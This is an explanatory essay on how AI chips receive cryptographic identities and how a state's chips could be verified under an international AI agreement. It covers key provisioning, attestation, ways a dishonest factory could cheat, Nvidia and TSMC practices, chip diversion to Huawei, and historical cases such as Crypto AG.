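# Trusting the factory that gives AI chips their identities in an inspected state

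## How a chip gets its identity and what a dishonest factory could do

AI chips are the processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Because large projects need so many, researchers have proposed that an international agreement on AI could be verified by counting and checking chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months at a time. One of the six approaches it describes relies on security functions inside the chips. No such treaty is in force, and much of the technology for one has yet to be built and tested.

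Under such an agreement, the inspected state would declare its AI chips, and an inspector (a rival state or an international body) would check each one. A printed serial number would help little, because anyone can copy it. The inspector would instead rely on a secret key inside each chip, which identifies the chip over a network. Factories usually create this key and record which chip it belongs to during testing, so a dishonest factory can undermine the check long before the first inspection.

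### From design file to data center

Engineers at a design company describe a chip's logic in a hardware language, and software turns the description into a layout file. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a cryptocurrency research company, compares this file to a giant layered image. To make the file, the designers need a kit of standard building blocks from the foundry, the factory that makes chips to a customer's design. Foundries guard these kits, and their contracts usually forbid customers to publish the layouts. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips, but many designers own no factory.

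The foundry prints the layout layer by layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many copies of the chip. Each copy is called a die. At this point the dies all have the same design, and the records don't distinguish between them.

That changes at wafer test. The most detailed public accounts of this step come from open-source projects for the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its key and checks the first software it runs. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the test equipment unlocks each die's test mode with a password-like token, calibrates and tests the circuits, and writes a device identifier into fuses, memory cells that can be written only once. It can then lock the die for shipment to the next plant.

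The next plant usually belongs to a packaging and test company. It cuts the wafer, discards the dies that failed, and mounts each good one in a package. OpenTitan's chip receives its cryptographic identity during the final test, which comes next. The tester logs the identifier and the results, then moves the chip from its test state into a production state. The chip gets its key and a certificate for that key only after this change. A server on the factory floor signs the certificate using a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that signs with a key and never releases it. The server then sends the certificate to a registry. Recording a new chip's identity and public key so that others can recognize the chip later is called enrollment.

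CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes much the same order for Caliptra, another open root of trust. The tester runs the wafer tests, writes the tokens that control later steps, tests again, and moves the chip into a manufacturing state. The tester then writes the unique device secret from which the chip derives its keys, collects a certificate request from the chip, sends the request to an HSM to be signed, and locks the chip into production. Fuses record each state, so a chip cannot go back to an earlier one. The guide leaves the security of the provisioning equipment outside its scope, which is reasonable in an engineering manual, but an inspector would have the most questions about that security.

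After final test, the chip goes to the companies that build boards and servers, and then to the data center. According to Flashbots, up to ten parties may gain access to the chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

### What a correct answer proves

A public-key signature scheme gives the chip two matching numbers, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The chip can use *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for any message *m*. Anyone who knows *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the signer used *sk*. Nobody can compute *sk* from *pk* in a practical amount of time, as long as the maker chose *sk* at random from a large enough range.

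An inspection uses this as follows.

1. The inspector picks a random number *n* that has never served before, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint *h* of the software it runs and returns *h* together with *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *h*), where ‖ means that one value follows the other.
3. The inspector verifies *s* with the public key on record and compares *h* with the fingerprints of permitted software.

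The signed answer is an attestation, and *sk* is the attestation key. In some designs, the secret inside the chip authorizes another key to sign instead of signing directly. The fresh nonce stops the inspected state from replaying an old answer. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds a time limit, so the verifier accepts an answer only if it arrives soon enough after the nonce was sent. It also warns that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the chip may have collected the facts it signs long before.

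The inspector also needs to know that *pk* belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate authority can vouch for this by signing a certificate, which states that a given public key belongs to a given chip of a given type. An inspector who trusts the authority's own key can check any number of chips they have never seen before. In the IETF's draft standard *PKIX Key Attestation* (2025), the chain of certificates ends at either the manufacturer or the operator of the device. The chain for Nvidia's accelerators, for example, ends at Nvidia. This works well in ordinary commerce, because a manufacturer loses customers if it vouches for fakes. Under an arms-control agreement, however, the manufacturer and the operator may both belong to the inspected state, and a certificate they issue for a fake chip will pass verification like any other.

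So a correct answer shows only that something at the other end of the line holds *sk*. It could be the declared AI chip or a cheap computer loaded with a copy of the key. Intel notes in its own description of attestation technology that anyone else who obtains a private key can pose as its owner. In an inspection, whoever holds *sk* can also sign any fingerprint *h*, including that of permitted software that no chip is running.

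Some attestation schemes don't allow chips to be counted. Intel designed its Enhanced Privacy ID, a group signature scheme, so that a verifier learns only that some genuine member of a group has signed. This protects the privacy of computer owners, but it also means that a hundred valid signatures could come from a hundred devices or from just one. An agreement that limits the number of chips therefore needs a separate key for every chip.

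### Three ways to create the key

The simplest way is key injection, in which a machine outside the chip creates the key and writes it in. Flashbots' example is the provisioning secret of SGX, a feature of Intel processors that runs a program in a protected area and attests to it. Intel creates this secret at its own facility, burns it into the processor's fuses and keeps it in a database so that its servers can recognize the processor later. In the original SGX scheme, the processor uses the secret to obtain its attestation key. Anyone with the database could therefore pose as any processor in it, which is why Flashbots rejects injection outright.

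Intel treats another SGX secret, the root seal key, differently. In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel states that it generates these keys at random, burns them into the fuses and then removes all traces from its systems. This may well be true, but the article gives customers who cannot validate how the key stays private from Intel no way to do so. A company's reputation may be enough for its customers to accept such a promise to delete, but it would count for much less between rival states.

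Injection can keep the key from workers on the factory floor. In OpenTitan's version, the server with the HSM creates the secrets and encrypts them for one particular chip, so the test equipment that carries them cannot read them. But whoever controls the server can keep a copy.

OpenTitan also supports a method in which the chip makes its own key. A random number generator on the chip turns electrical noise into random bits, the chip stores the resulting secret, and only the public key leaves it. The factory server checks that the public key comes from the expected device and signs the certificate. If the circuit follows the design, the factory learns nothing secret. A dishonest factory could get around this in two ways. It could read the key out of the chip before the protections are active, which is easier if the key is stored in fuses because a blown fuse is fairly large and so easier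 to find. Or it could build a generator whose numbers look random but which the factory can compute. Flashbots suggests sampling the generator's output to check its distribution. This test would detect a broken generator but not a good cipher put in its place, because the cipher's output also looks random to anyone without its key.

Flashbots points out that a chip could create its key only when it reaches the operator or at the moment of verification, so the people who handled it earlier would never have had a key to steal. An agreement could also have both sides take part in creating the key, so that neither could predict it alone.

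The remaining method uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from the random manufacturing variations of one chip. No process is precise enough to make two chips exactly alike, so two copies of the same PUF circuit give different keys. The chip does not need to store its key because it can derive it again each time it starts. According to Flashbots, the method also depends on the claims that an attempt to read the structure destroys the key and that the variations contain enough randomness. Only tests on real circuits can support these claims, since neither follows from the fact that chips vary.

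A PUF does not guarantee that the chip's key stays secret from the factory either. In *COMA*, a design for chips from untrusted foundries, Azar, Farahmand and colleagues (2019) consider a chip on which burning one set of fuses enables readout of the PUF key and burning another disables it. They note that an untrusted foundry could burn the enabling fuses, read the key and repair the fuses before shipping the chip. In their own design, the chip encrypts its PUF responses under the enrollment authority's public key, so the foundry sees only ciphertext. The foundry could still replace the PUF with an imitation, such as a small cipher with a fixed key that the foundry knows. Azar and colleagues expect such an imitation to differ from a real PUF in area and power use, and suggest comparing the responses it gives to closely related challenges, but they leave tests for specific types of PUF to future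 work.

The methods differ most in how hard it is for the factory to cheat. With injection, a dishonest factory only has to keep a file of the keys, and no later examination of the chip will reveal that the file exists. To cheat with a chip that makes its own key, by either method, the factory would have to attack the chip or alter its circuits. An inspector has some hope of finding an alteration because it is physical, though how much hope depends on imaging. This is a good reason to forbid injection in any agreement, whoever owns the factory.

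### Five failures

Suppose a factory declares 100,000 chips but makes 105,000. The inspected state wants to use the extra 5,000 without the inspector noticing, and the factory can help in several ways.

The factory can leave the 5,000 chips out of the record. A *chip left out of the record* has no enrolled identity and doesn't need one, because its owner will never present it for inspection. The inspector challenges 100,000 chips, receives 100,000 correct answers and learns nothing about the other 5,000. No key scheme helps, because each tests only the chips that somebody has declared. Counting wafers and dies might help, but the factory can falsify that count too. If 105,000 of the 150,000 dies it cut worked, the true yield was 70 percent. By reporting 66.7 percent, the factory counts 5,000 working chips as scrap. Azar and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a foundry understates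 its yield to obtain extra chip IDs from the design's owner.

*ICtoken* (2024), a proposal to track chips on a blockchain, treats overbuilt chips as a solved problem partly because the design's owner has not enrolled them, so nobody can sell them under the original brand. This deters commercial sellers, but not a government filling a secret data center, which does not care about the brand. *ICtoken* also relies on locks that keep unauthorized chips from working. These would be more useful, but only if the inspected state and its companies do not hold the unlock codes.

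A *copied key* is an attestation key with a duplicate held outside the chip. The factory might keep duplicates for 5,000 of the declared chips. The inspected state could then move those chips to a secret site and leave ordinary computers in the declared racks to answer the inspector's challenges with the duplicates. The inspector would still count 100,000 chips unless he opened the racks. Even if he found real AI chips there, he could not rely on their attestations about their software, because anyone with the duplicates could produce those attestations elsewhere.

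With a *predictable key*, no copy exists, but the factory can calculate the key when it wants it. If a generator's output depends on a starting value of only 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could derive the public key for each value and compare it with the public keys on record. At a million values a second, it would try them all in about 72 minutes, and one pass would cover all 100,000 chips. The consequences are the same as for a copied key, but observers in the factory could watch the whole enrollment, see that no secret ever left a chip, and still not detect the deception.

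*One identity on two chips* means that two real AI chips carry the same key and the same entry in the record. If the factory duplicates 5,000 of 100,000 identities this way, it makes 105,000 chips. An inspector who finds one of the extra chips in a warehouse or on a truck can't tell it from a declared chip, because it is the same product and answers with a declared chip's identity. The inspector can discover the fraud only by finding both chips of a pair at once, or by finding them in places too far apart for one chip to have traveled between them in the time available.

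This failure appears in the engineering literature as both a deliberate attack and a design flaw. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a test facility that secretly observes a chip's identifier during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. It proposes keeping the chip physically inside an HSM for the whole procedure, and assumes that the factory could destroy this module but not corrupt its actions or messages. That is a strong assumption if the module is in a building controlled by a hostile state. Azar and colleagues find the design flaw in an earlier scheme, FORTIS, which they criticize for putting identical public and private keys in every chip it protects, making it impossible to tell one device from another.

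The last failure is an *altered circuit*, or hardware Trojan, which is a hidden change that makes the chip misbehave. The record may be complete and every key unique, but the factory has changed the root of trust so that it reports the fingerprint of permitted software whatever the chip is running, or reveals its key when it receives a secret signal. The change can be small. According to Flashbots, a circuit that detects one particular 64-bit value takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. The factory can also alter a circuit to cause another failure, for example by weakening the random number generator to make keys predictable.

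Research on chip identity tends to assume away part of this problem. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) acknowledges that a PUF helps secure the key but does not prove that the hardware matches its design, unless the key depends on the chip's entire circuitry. *InterPUF* (2026) aims to avoid trusting any single company when a chip is assembled from several parts, but it assumes that enrollment takes place in a trusted environment and deliberately does not cover parts that contain Trojans. OpenTitan does not trust the foundry or the packaging company with secrets, but it assumes that they will not collude to defeat the step in which a chip authenticates itself before enrollment. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that buys from independent suppliers. In an inspected state, the foundry, the packaging company and the enrollment server may all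 answer to one government, so safeguards need to account for collusion among them.

### Two fears, three arrangements

The risks described so far are to the inspector. Forged identities could mean that the chips he checks are not the chips on the list, or not all of them, or that their attestations are false. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, which they expect to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress.

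If the inspected state must use chips from a foreign factory, its own worry is that they contain hidden functions. A chip might copy out the models and data it processes, report on work that the agreement does not cover, or stop working in a crisis. Baker and colleagues ask for verification that keeps models, data and code confidential. They also advise caution with mechanisms that can enforce as well as verify, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

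The two fears overlap technically, because an altered circuit can forge an attestation for the inspected state or spy for the inspector. But the two sides would trust different factories. The inspected state would feel safest with chips from its own factory, where the inspector has most reason to expect fraud. If the inspector controlled the factory, the inspector would feel safest and the inspected state would have most reason to fear spying.

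States could settle on one of three arrangements. If the chips come from the inspected state's own foundries, that state has little reason to fear hidden functions, but the inspector has to consider all five failures. If the foundry is in a third country, the inspected and inspecting states each have to judge how much influence the other has over it. Under joint observation, both states watch the chips being made, tested and enrolled, so the foundry has to show experts from rival states processes that it normally hides even from its customers.

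## Nvidia accelerators made in Taiwan: enrollment through a third-country foundry

Nvidia designs AI accelerators in the United States but has no chip factories. It orders the dies from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker, and sells the finished products in many countries. This trade is the closest existing parallel to enrollment through a third-country foundry, though neither company set it up with arms control in mind. The dies come from Taiwan, which neither Washington nor Beijing governs, and Nvidia already gives each accelerator a signing key and a certificate.

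### How the H100 gets its key

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in late 2022. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes it as the first AI accelerator with comprehensive features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. Before sending anything to the chip, the customer checks that it is genuine and is running approved firmware, the software built into the device. An inspector could use much the same check.

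*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes Nvidia's enrollment procedure. During manufacturing, the company burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key. A customer can fetch the certificate from the chip, or from an Nvidia server using an identifier embedded in the chip.

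If there were copies of the key to destroy, something outside the chip must have held it, so the H100 appears to use key injection. An inspector would therefore have to rely on Nvidia's promise to delete the copies, as Intel's customers rely on Intel's. Nvidia states that in its newer GB200 systems, only the attesting devices hold the private keys for the switches, and it may have changed the procedure for later accelerators too. Rival states would want to verify this themselves, especially after the failures of Crypto AG, Gemalto and Infineon, three European suppliers of security products.

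The chip signs its attestation report with a separate attestation key, not with its identity key. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, the chip derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The report has room for 64 fingerprints, and the verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

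According to Nertney, the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A cloud customer can accept this because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own chips. An inspected state has more to gain, and could try to read the keys out of its chips without ruining them. It could then use those keys to answer the inspector from ordinary computers, even if Nvidia and TSMC had both been honest.

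### Who could certify a false chip

The inspector's confidence in the identity key depends on a chain of certificates that ends at Nvidia's root. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists five certificates in the H100's chain. The last column below follows from their signing order.

| Certificate | Who signs it | What someone who misuses its key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The root itself | Create false authorities at every lower level, and through them any number of false GPUs |
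| Model | Root | Create a false provisioner, and through it any number of false GPUs |
| Provisioner | Model authority | Certify any public key as that of a genuine GPU |
| Device identity | Provisioner | Pose as one existing GPU by certifying false attestation keys in its name |
| Attestation | Device identity key | Sign false reports for one GPU until a firmware change gives it a new key |

The H100 is a type of chip called a graphics processing unit (GPU). The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate, so a corrupted driver cannot substitute another. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. Neither precaution helps if a genuine provisioner certifies a chip that does not exist.

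For some other products, Nvidia discloses where it keeps these keys. Switch trays connect the chips in a rack of accelerators to one another. Nvidia's documentation for them describes a root authority under a central company service, a second authority at headquarters, and a third level called the provisioning facility. Authorities at the third level certify the devices directly, and Nvidia runs instances of them for each manufacturing facility. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page offers four third-level certificates for a single line of switch trays. For the ConnectX-8, a network chip, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes three levels of certificate that come with the device's software image and a fourth that the factory writes into protected memory.

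The GPU's provisioner has the same position in the certificate chain as the switch tray's provisioning facility. Nvidia also publishes second-level and third-level certificates for devices separately from those for platforms such as the switch trays. GPUs could therefore plausibly have a separate authority for each plant, but the published description of their chain does not confirm or rule this out.

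An inspector would need to know whether each plant has its own authority to certify chips, shares a signing key with other plants, or sends requests for Nvidia to sign at headquarters. If each plant had its own authority, the inspector could reject the output of one suspect plant and still accept the rest, and could compare the number of certificates from each plant with the number of chips it shipped. If several plants shared one key, a thief at any of them could certify false chips, and the certificates would not show which plant they came from. If Nvidia kept the key at headquarters, a dishonest plant would have to get headquarters to sign its false requests.

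### What each company could do alone

TSMC could make extra wafers, report working dies as scrap or alter the circuits. It would need the provisioner key to certify the extra dies, and nothing in the chain suggests that TSMC holds it. An inspector who found an uncertified chip would know at once that something was wrong, but a secret data center could perhaps still use such a chip.

If a packaging and test firm operates the station that injects the keys, its staff are best placed to copy them. If the station can also obtain certificates without further checks, they could enroll chips that do not exist. OpenTitan's method of encrypting each secret for a particular chip would prevent copying at the station but not false enrollments. If the foundry also packages the chips, one company has the opportunities of both a foundry and a packaging firm.

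Nvidia could certify false chips without a factory. Nertney notes that it also writes and signs all the firmware that runs on the GPU, and Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes the service the company operates to report the status of device certificates. If Nvidia revoked a genuine chip's certificate, the chip would fail inspection and its owner would appear to be cheating.

The foundry is in a third country, but an American company, Nvidia, issues the certificates that give the chips their identities. If the United States were inspecting China, a company under the inspector's own laws would control the certificates, and China would have to worry about false revocations as well as hidden functions. If China were inspecting the United States, its inspectors would have to accept certificates from a company in the inspected state. The US government could order Nvidia to certify cheap computers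 as H100s, and TSMC would have no part in the fraud and no way to prevent it.

Splitting the work between companies does give an inspector one advantage that a factory doing everything would not. TSMC can count working dies and Nvidia can count certificates, so the inspector can compare the two totals. In the earlier example, TSMC would report 105,000 working dies and Nvidia 100,000 certificates, and somebody would have to account for the other 5,000. Some dies fail during packaging, so a gap alone isn't proof of cheating, but the inspector could ask the packaging firm to produce the failed dies. People in at least two companies would have to cooperate to hide the gap.

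An agreement could also add a second certificate authority. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware designs, has a specification that lets an owner other than the maker issue an identity certificate for a device. The ConnectX-8 has free slots for customers' certificate chains. A treaty body could sign each chip's public key after its own examination, and Nvidia could then no longer add chips to the record on its own. The second signature would not help if someone had copied a chip's private key before the examination.

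### Chip IDs and a public commitment

Besides its key, each chip carries an electronic chip ID, which the tester wrote into its fuses at wafer test. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, this number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer. An inspector can read it with a standard adapter through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. On an H100, the inspector would first have to turn off confidential mode, which according to Nertney disables the test port.

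The ID is hard to change because nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically. If a blown fuse counts as 1, a cheat can turn 0101 into 0111 but never into 0001. To write an arbitrary number, he would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, and Cankaya expects laboratories to find traces of this. But the ID is no more secret than a printed serial number, so it cannot replace the signing key.

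Cankaya infers from ordinary industry practice that TSMC has recorded these IDs for every chip it has made in recent years, and proposes that TSMC protect the record against later tampering. One concern is tampering by insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. An employee who can photograph confidential screens might also be able to delete the records of smuggled chips.

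The protection is a Merkle tree, which reduces a long list to one short number called the root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips and keep the list private. As a toy example, suppose four chips have the IDs 211, 212, 213 and 214, and the rule for combining two numbers *x* and *y* is to keep the last three digits of 7*x* + 13*y*.

1. Combining 211 and 212 gives 4,233, which leaves 233.
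2. Combining 213 and 214 gives 4,273, which leaves 273.
3. Combining 233 and 273 gives 5,180, which leaves 180.

TSMC publishes 180. Later, an insider changes 213 to 219 in the database. The second step now gives 315 and the third gives 726 instead of 180, so anyone who checks the list against the published root can see that somebody has changed it. TSMC can also prove that chip 213 was on the original list without showing the whole list. It gives 214 and 233 to the inspector, who repeats the second and third steps and gets 180. For a million chips, the proof would take about 20 numbers.

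With a rule this simple, a forger could easily find another list that also gives 180. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second list with the same result. They should also mix a random number into each entry, because chip IDs follow a pattern and an inspector who received the hash of a neighboring entry could otherwise guess the ID behind it.

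Suppose TSMC made a fifth chip, 215, and left it out from the start. The root is still 180 and every proof still works. If an inspector found chip 215, TSMC could not produce a proof for it, and the chip would be good evidence of cheating. But the published root would have given him no reason to look for it. If TSMC had instead given the fifth chip the same ID as chip 213, it would pass the check.

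Cankaya finds this objection somewhat contrived, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before any government had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for existing chips and a good reason to publish a root now, but it is weaker for chips made after an agreement, when a government would have an obvious motive to keep some off the list.

The format of the ID could make omissions harder. All wafers of a given product carry dies at the same coordinates. If TSMC had to list every die, including failed ones, and inspectors could see the full list, a missing die would leave a gap in its wafer. To hide chips, TSMC would then have to omit whole wafers or record good dies as scrap. Cankaya's version does not show inspectors this list, since it keeps even the size of each batch private.

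A record made at the factory also cannot show where a chip went afterwards. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip on. These signatures would help trace a chip through honest companies, but the scheme depends on every company naming its real customer.

### Exact records and a false customer

TSMC has already made chips for a customer that hid the real buyer. The United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade restriction list in 2019, and TSMC needed an American license to make chips for it. In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment.

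The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said government officials had told it that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim of RAND, another research institute, put the number of chips matching the design at almost 3 million, Focus Taiwan reported. Neither figure comes from TSMC's own records, which would presumably give the exact number.

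It is harder to establish what TSMC knew at the time. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, Anton Shilov argues that a foundry cannot tell from a design who created it or who will use it. He adds that this order should have raised suspicion, because a little-known company was requesting a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*, citing Reuters, reports that the new chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had also made. TSMC could therefore have compared the two layouts. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei.

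TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo at about the time of the discovery. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a chip might have reached a restricted company. The US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its restriction list in January 2025. That April, Reuters sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (South China Morning Post). The legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, so a fine that large would require transactions worth at least $500 million. The department had not yet taken official action against TSMC. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*).

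A Merkle tree would not have stopped this. TSMC could have listed every die correctly, with Sophgo as the customer, and every proof would have worked. The list would have become useful only after someone examined an Ascend 910B and read the chip ID, which would have traced it to Sophgo's orders. Sales of chips that ended up in an undeclared data center in an inspected state would likewise look the same on paper as millions of legitimate sales.

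Finished accelerators can be diverted in the same way. In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that they suspect of diverting chips. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. An agreement would therefore need foundries and chip companies to identify the final users of large orders, and inspectors to visit some of those users.

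### Whether any leading-edge foundry is neutral

The case for a third-country foundry depends on that country favoring neither side. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the main alternative to TSMC outside the United States and China is Samsung, in South Korea.

Taiwan would be a difficult choice for both states. Beijing claims the island, and Taiwan depends on American support against that claim. TSMC also has to follow American export rules because it uses American technology, and its conduct in the Sophgo affair shows how closely it works with Washington. Chinese inspectors would suspect that the United States could get favors from TSMC, including an altered circuit. American officials worry that China could gain influence over the factory through its agents or by taking the island.

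South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and American controls also reach its factories. Since the end of 2025, TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix have needed yearly approval from Washington to bring American equipment into their plants in China, according to a Tom's Hardware report reposted by SoylentNews. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million after completing equipment in South Korea and sending it to SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The company appears to have believed that completing the machines in South Korea took them outside American jurisdiction, but the Commerce Department rejected that argument.

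South Korea has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, signing its founding declaration in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan and Singapore. The State Department, which runs the initiative, said it would reduce reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure other countries. VOA (2026) reported that in November 2026 ten countries, not including Taiwan, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

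The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and computer networks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* cites a person familiar with the text who said that the pact does not single out China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. A Korean foundry could still enroll chips honestly, but a Chinese government choosing a neutral factory would probably not start with a country that had just pledged to help the United States keep AI technology from "hostile actors".

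A new foundry in some uncommitted country would run into the same problem through its suppliers. The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, and the Netherlands was among the countries that American officials expected to sign the declaration next. A foundry that makes these chips therefore cannot be neutral in the ordinary sense. American inspectors of Chinese data centers might still accept the existing foundries, because they would mainly want a factory that the Chinese government does not control. Chinese inspectors of American data centers would be much less likely to accept them, and an agreement between the two countries would probably need both kinds of inspection.

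### Dependence and exposure to cut-off

This arrangement costs little because the factories exist, Nvidia already issues certificates, and Cankaya expects publishing the roots to cost practically nothing. The larger drawback is that a foreign government could stop the supply of chips to an inspected state that cannot make equivalent ones itself.

The American rules of November 2026 show how quickly that can happen. The Commerce Department released an interim rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that foreign foundries must investigate their customers more thoroughly. They must also presume that a logic chip made with 16-nanometer or finer technology is a controlled AI chip if it meets certain transistor counts, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. Designers with headquarters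 or parent companies in China and certain other countries can no longer rebut the presumption unless Washington has authorized or approved them.

The presumption addresses the weakness that Sophgo exploited, because a foundry no longer has to identify the real customer before refusing an order. It also affects companies that have done nothing wrong. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back several shipments to designers in China and elsewhere while it reviewed them, though TSMC has not confirmed this. The rule also added a license requirement for advanced chips bound for Singapore, even though Singapore is a U.S. partner and signed the San Francisco Declaration that same month.

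China has objected to Nvidia's chips on security grounds, and the risk that supply could stop within days gives it another reason to prefer its own chips. It can retaliate to some extent, because advanced industries everywhere need its rare earths and it has tightened export controls on them. Both governments might therefore have an interest in an agreement that guarantees deliveries. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the agreement itself, and would probably fail in the very crisis when the inspected state needed it.

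A cut-off would also affect chips already in place. They would continue to compute, but the usual attestation check relies on Nvidia's servers for reference values and certificate status. Nertney describes a local check for sites without a network connection and warns that its information on revoked certificates may be out of date. If Nvidia withdrew its services, inspectors could still verify signatures with saved certificates, but they would have no reference values for later firmware and could not learn that Nvidia had revoked a stolen key.

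## Crypto AG, Gemalto and Infineon: three suppliers whose keys or machines failed their customers

An inspector who relies on a foreign chipmaker's records depends on a company he does not run, and so does an inspected state that buys its chips abroad. Governments and phone operators have depended on such suppliers before. Crypto AG of Switzerland, which sold cipher machines, had secret owners. Foreign intelligence services targeted the keys in SIM cards sold by Gemalto of the Netherlands. The identity-card chips sold by Infineon of Germany made keys that outsiders could calculate. None of these companies made AI accelerators, but a third-country foundry could fail in the same ways.

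### Crypto AG's hidden owners

From the 1950s, Crypto AG made machines in Switzerland that governments used to encrypt their messages. Its Swedish founder, Boris Hagelin, had an unwritten understanding with American intelligence. According to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), Hagelin agreed to sell inferior machines to certain countries and to offer the United States his company first when he retired. On 4 June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG together.

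The main official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The delegation questioned 32 current and former officials and read files that the intelligence service had kept in an old wartime command facility. It also obtained the American services' internal history of the operation, which it considered authentic despite errors about Switzerland. Crypto AG made machines in two grades, "strong" and "weak", and an intelligence service could break the weak ones with realistic effort.

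*How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), an article from the German public broadcaster DW, says more than 120 countries bought the machines, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, says over sixty did. The buyers included Iran, Saudi Arabia, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to the Daily Herald. Dobson says the targets included allies such as Italy and Greece, and that only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were exempt. The Soviet Union and China, the two states whose messages the West most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG.

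In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had weaknesses built into machines for export. The army's signals office suggested obtaining a suspect machine abroad, but it didn't get one until 1982, from a neighboring country. A year later it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though it found that the machine's logic circuit did not match the user documentation.

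A second chance came after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He returned to Switzerland in January 1993, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers of the company. Only two of them could report alleged tampering, and the others had heard only rumors. The police traced the ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, but their final report, in May 1995, admitted that they had not been able to identify the true owners.

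The Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that it exported weak machines, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It wanted to read the weak machines' traffic itself and collected technical details to do so, later with American consent. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA carried on alone until it dissolved the company in 2018, according to DW.

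The Swiss service did not inform any defense minister until 2019. The American history claims that a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board had told the defense minister in the 1990s. The former minister told the GPDel that he could not remember hearing anything about the ownership, and the GPDel could not determine whether he had been told.

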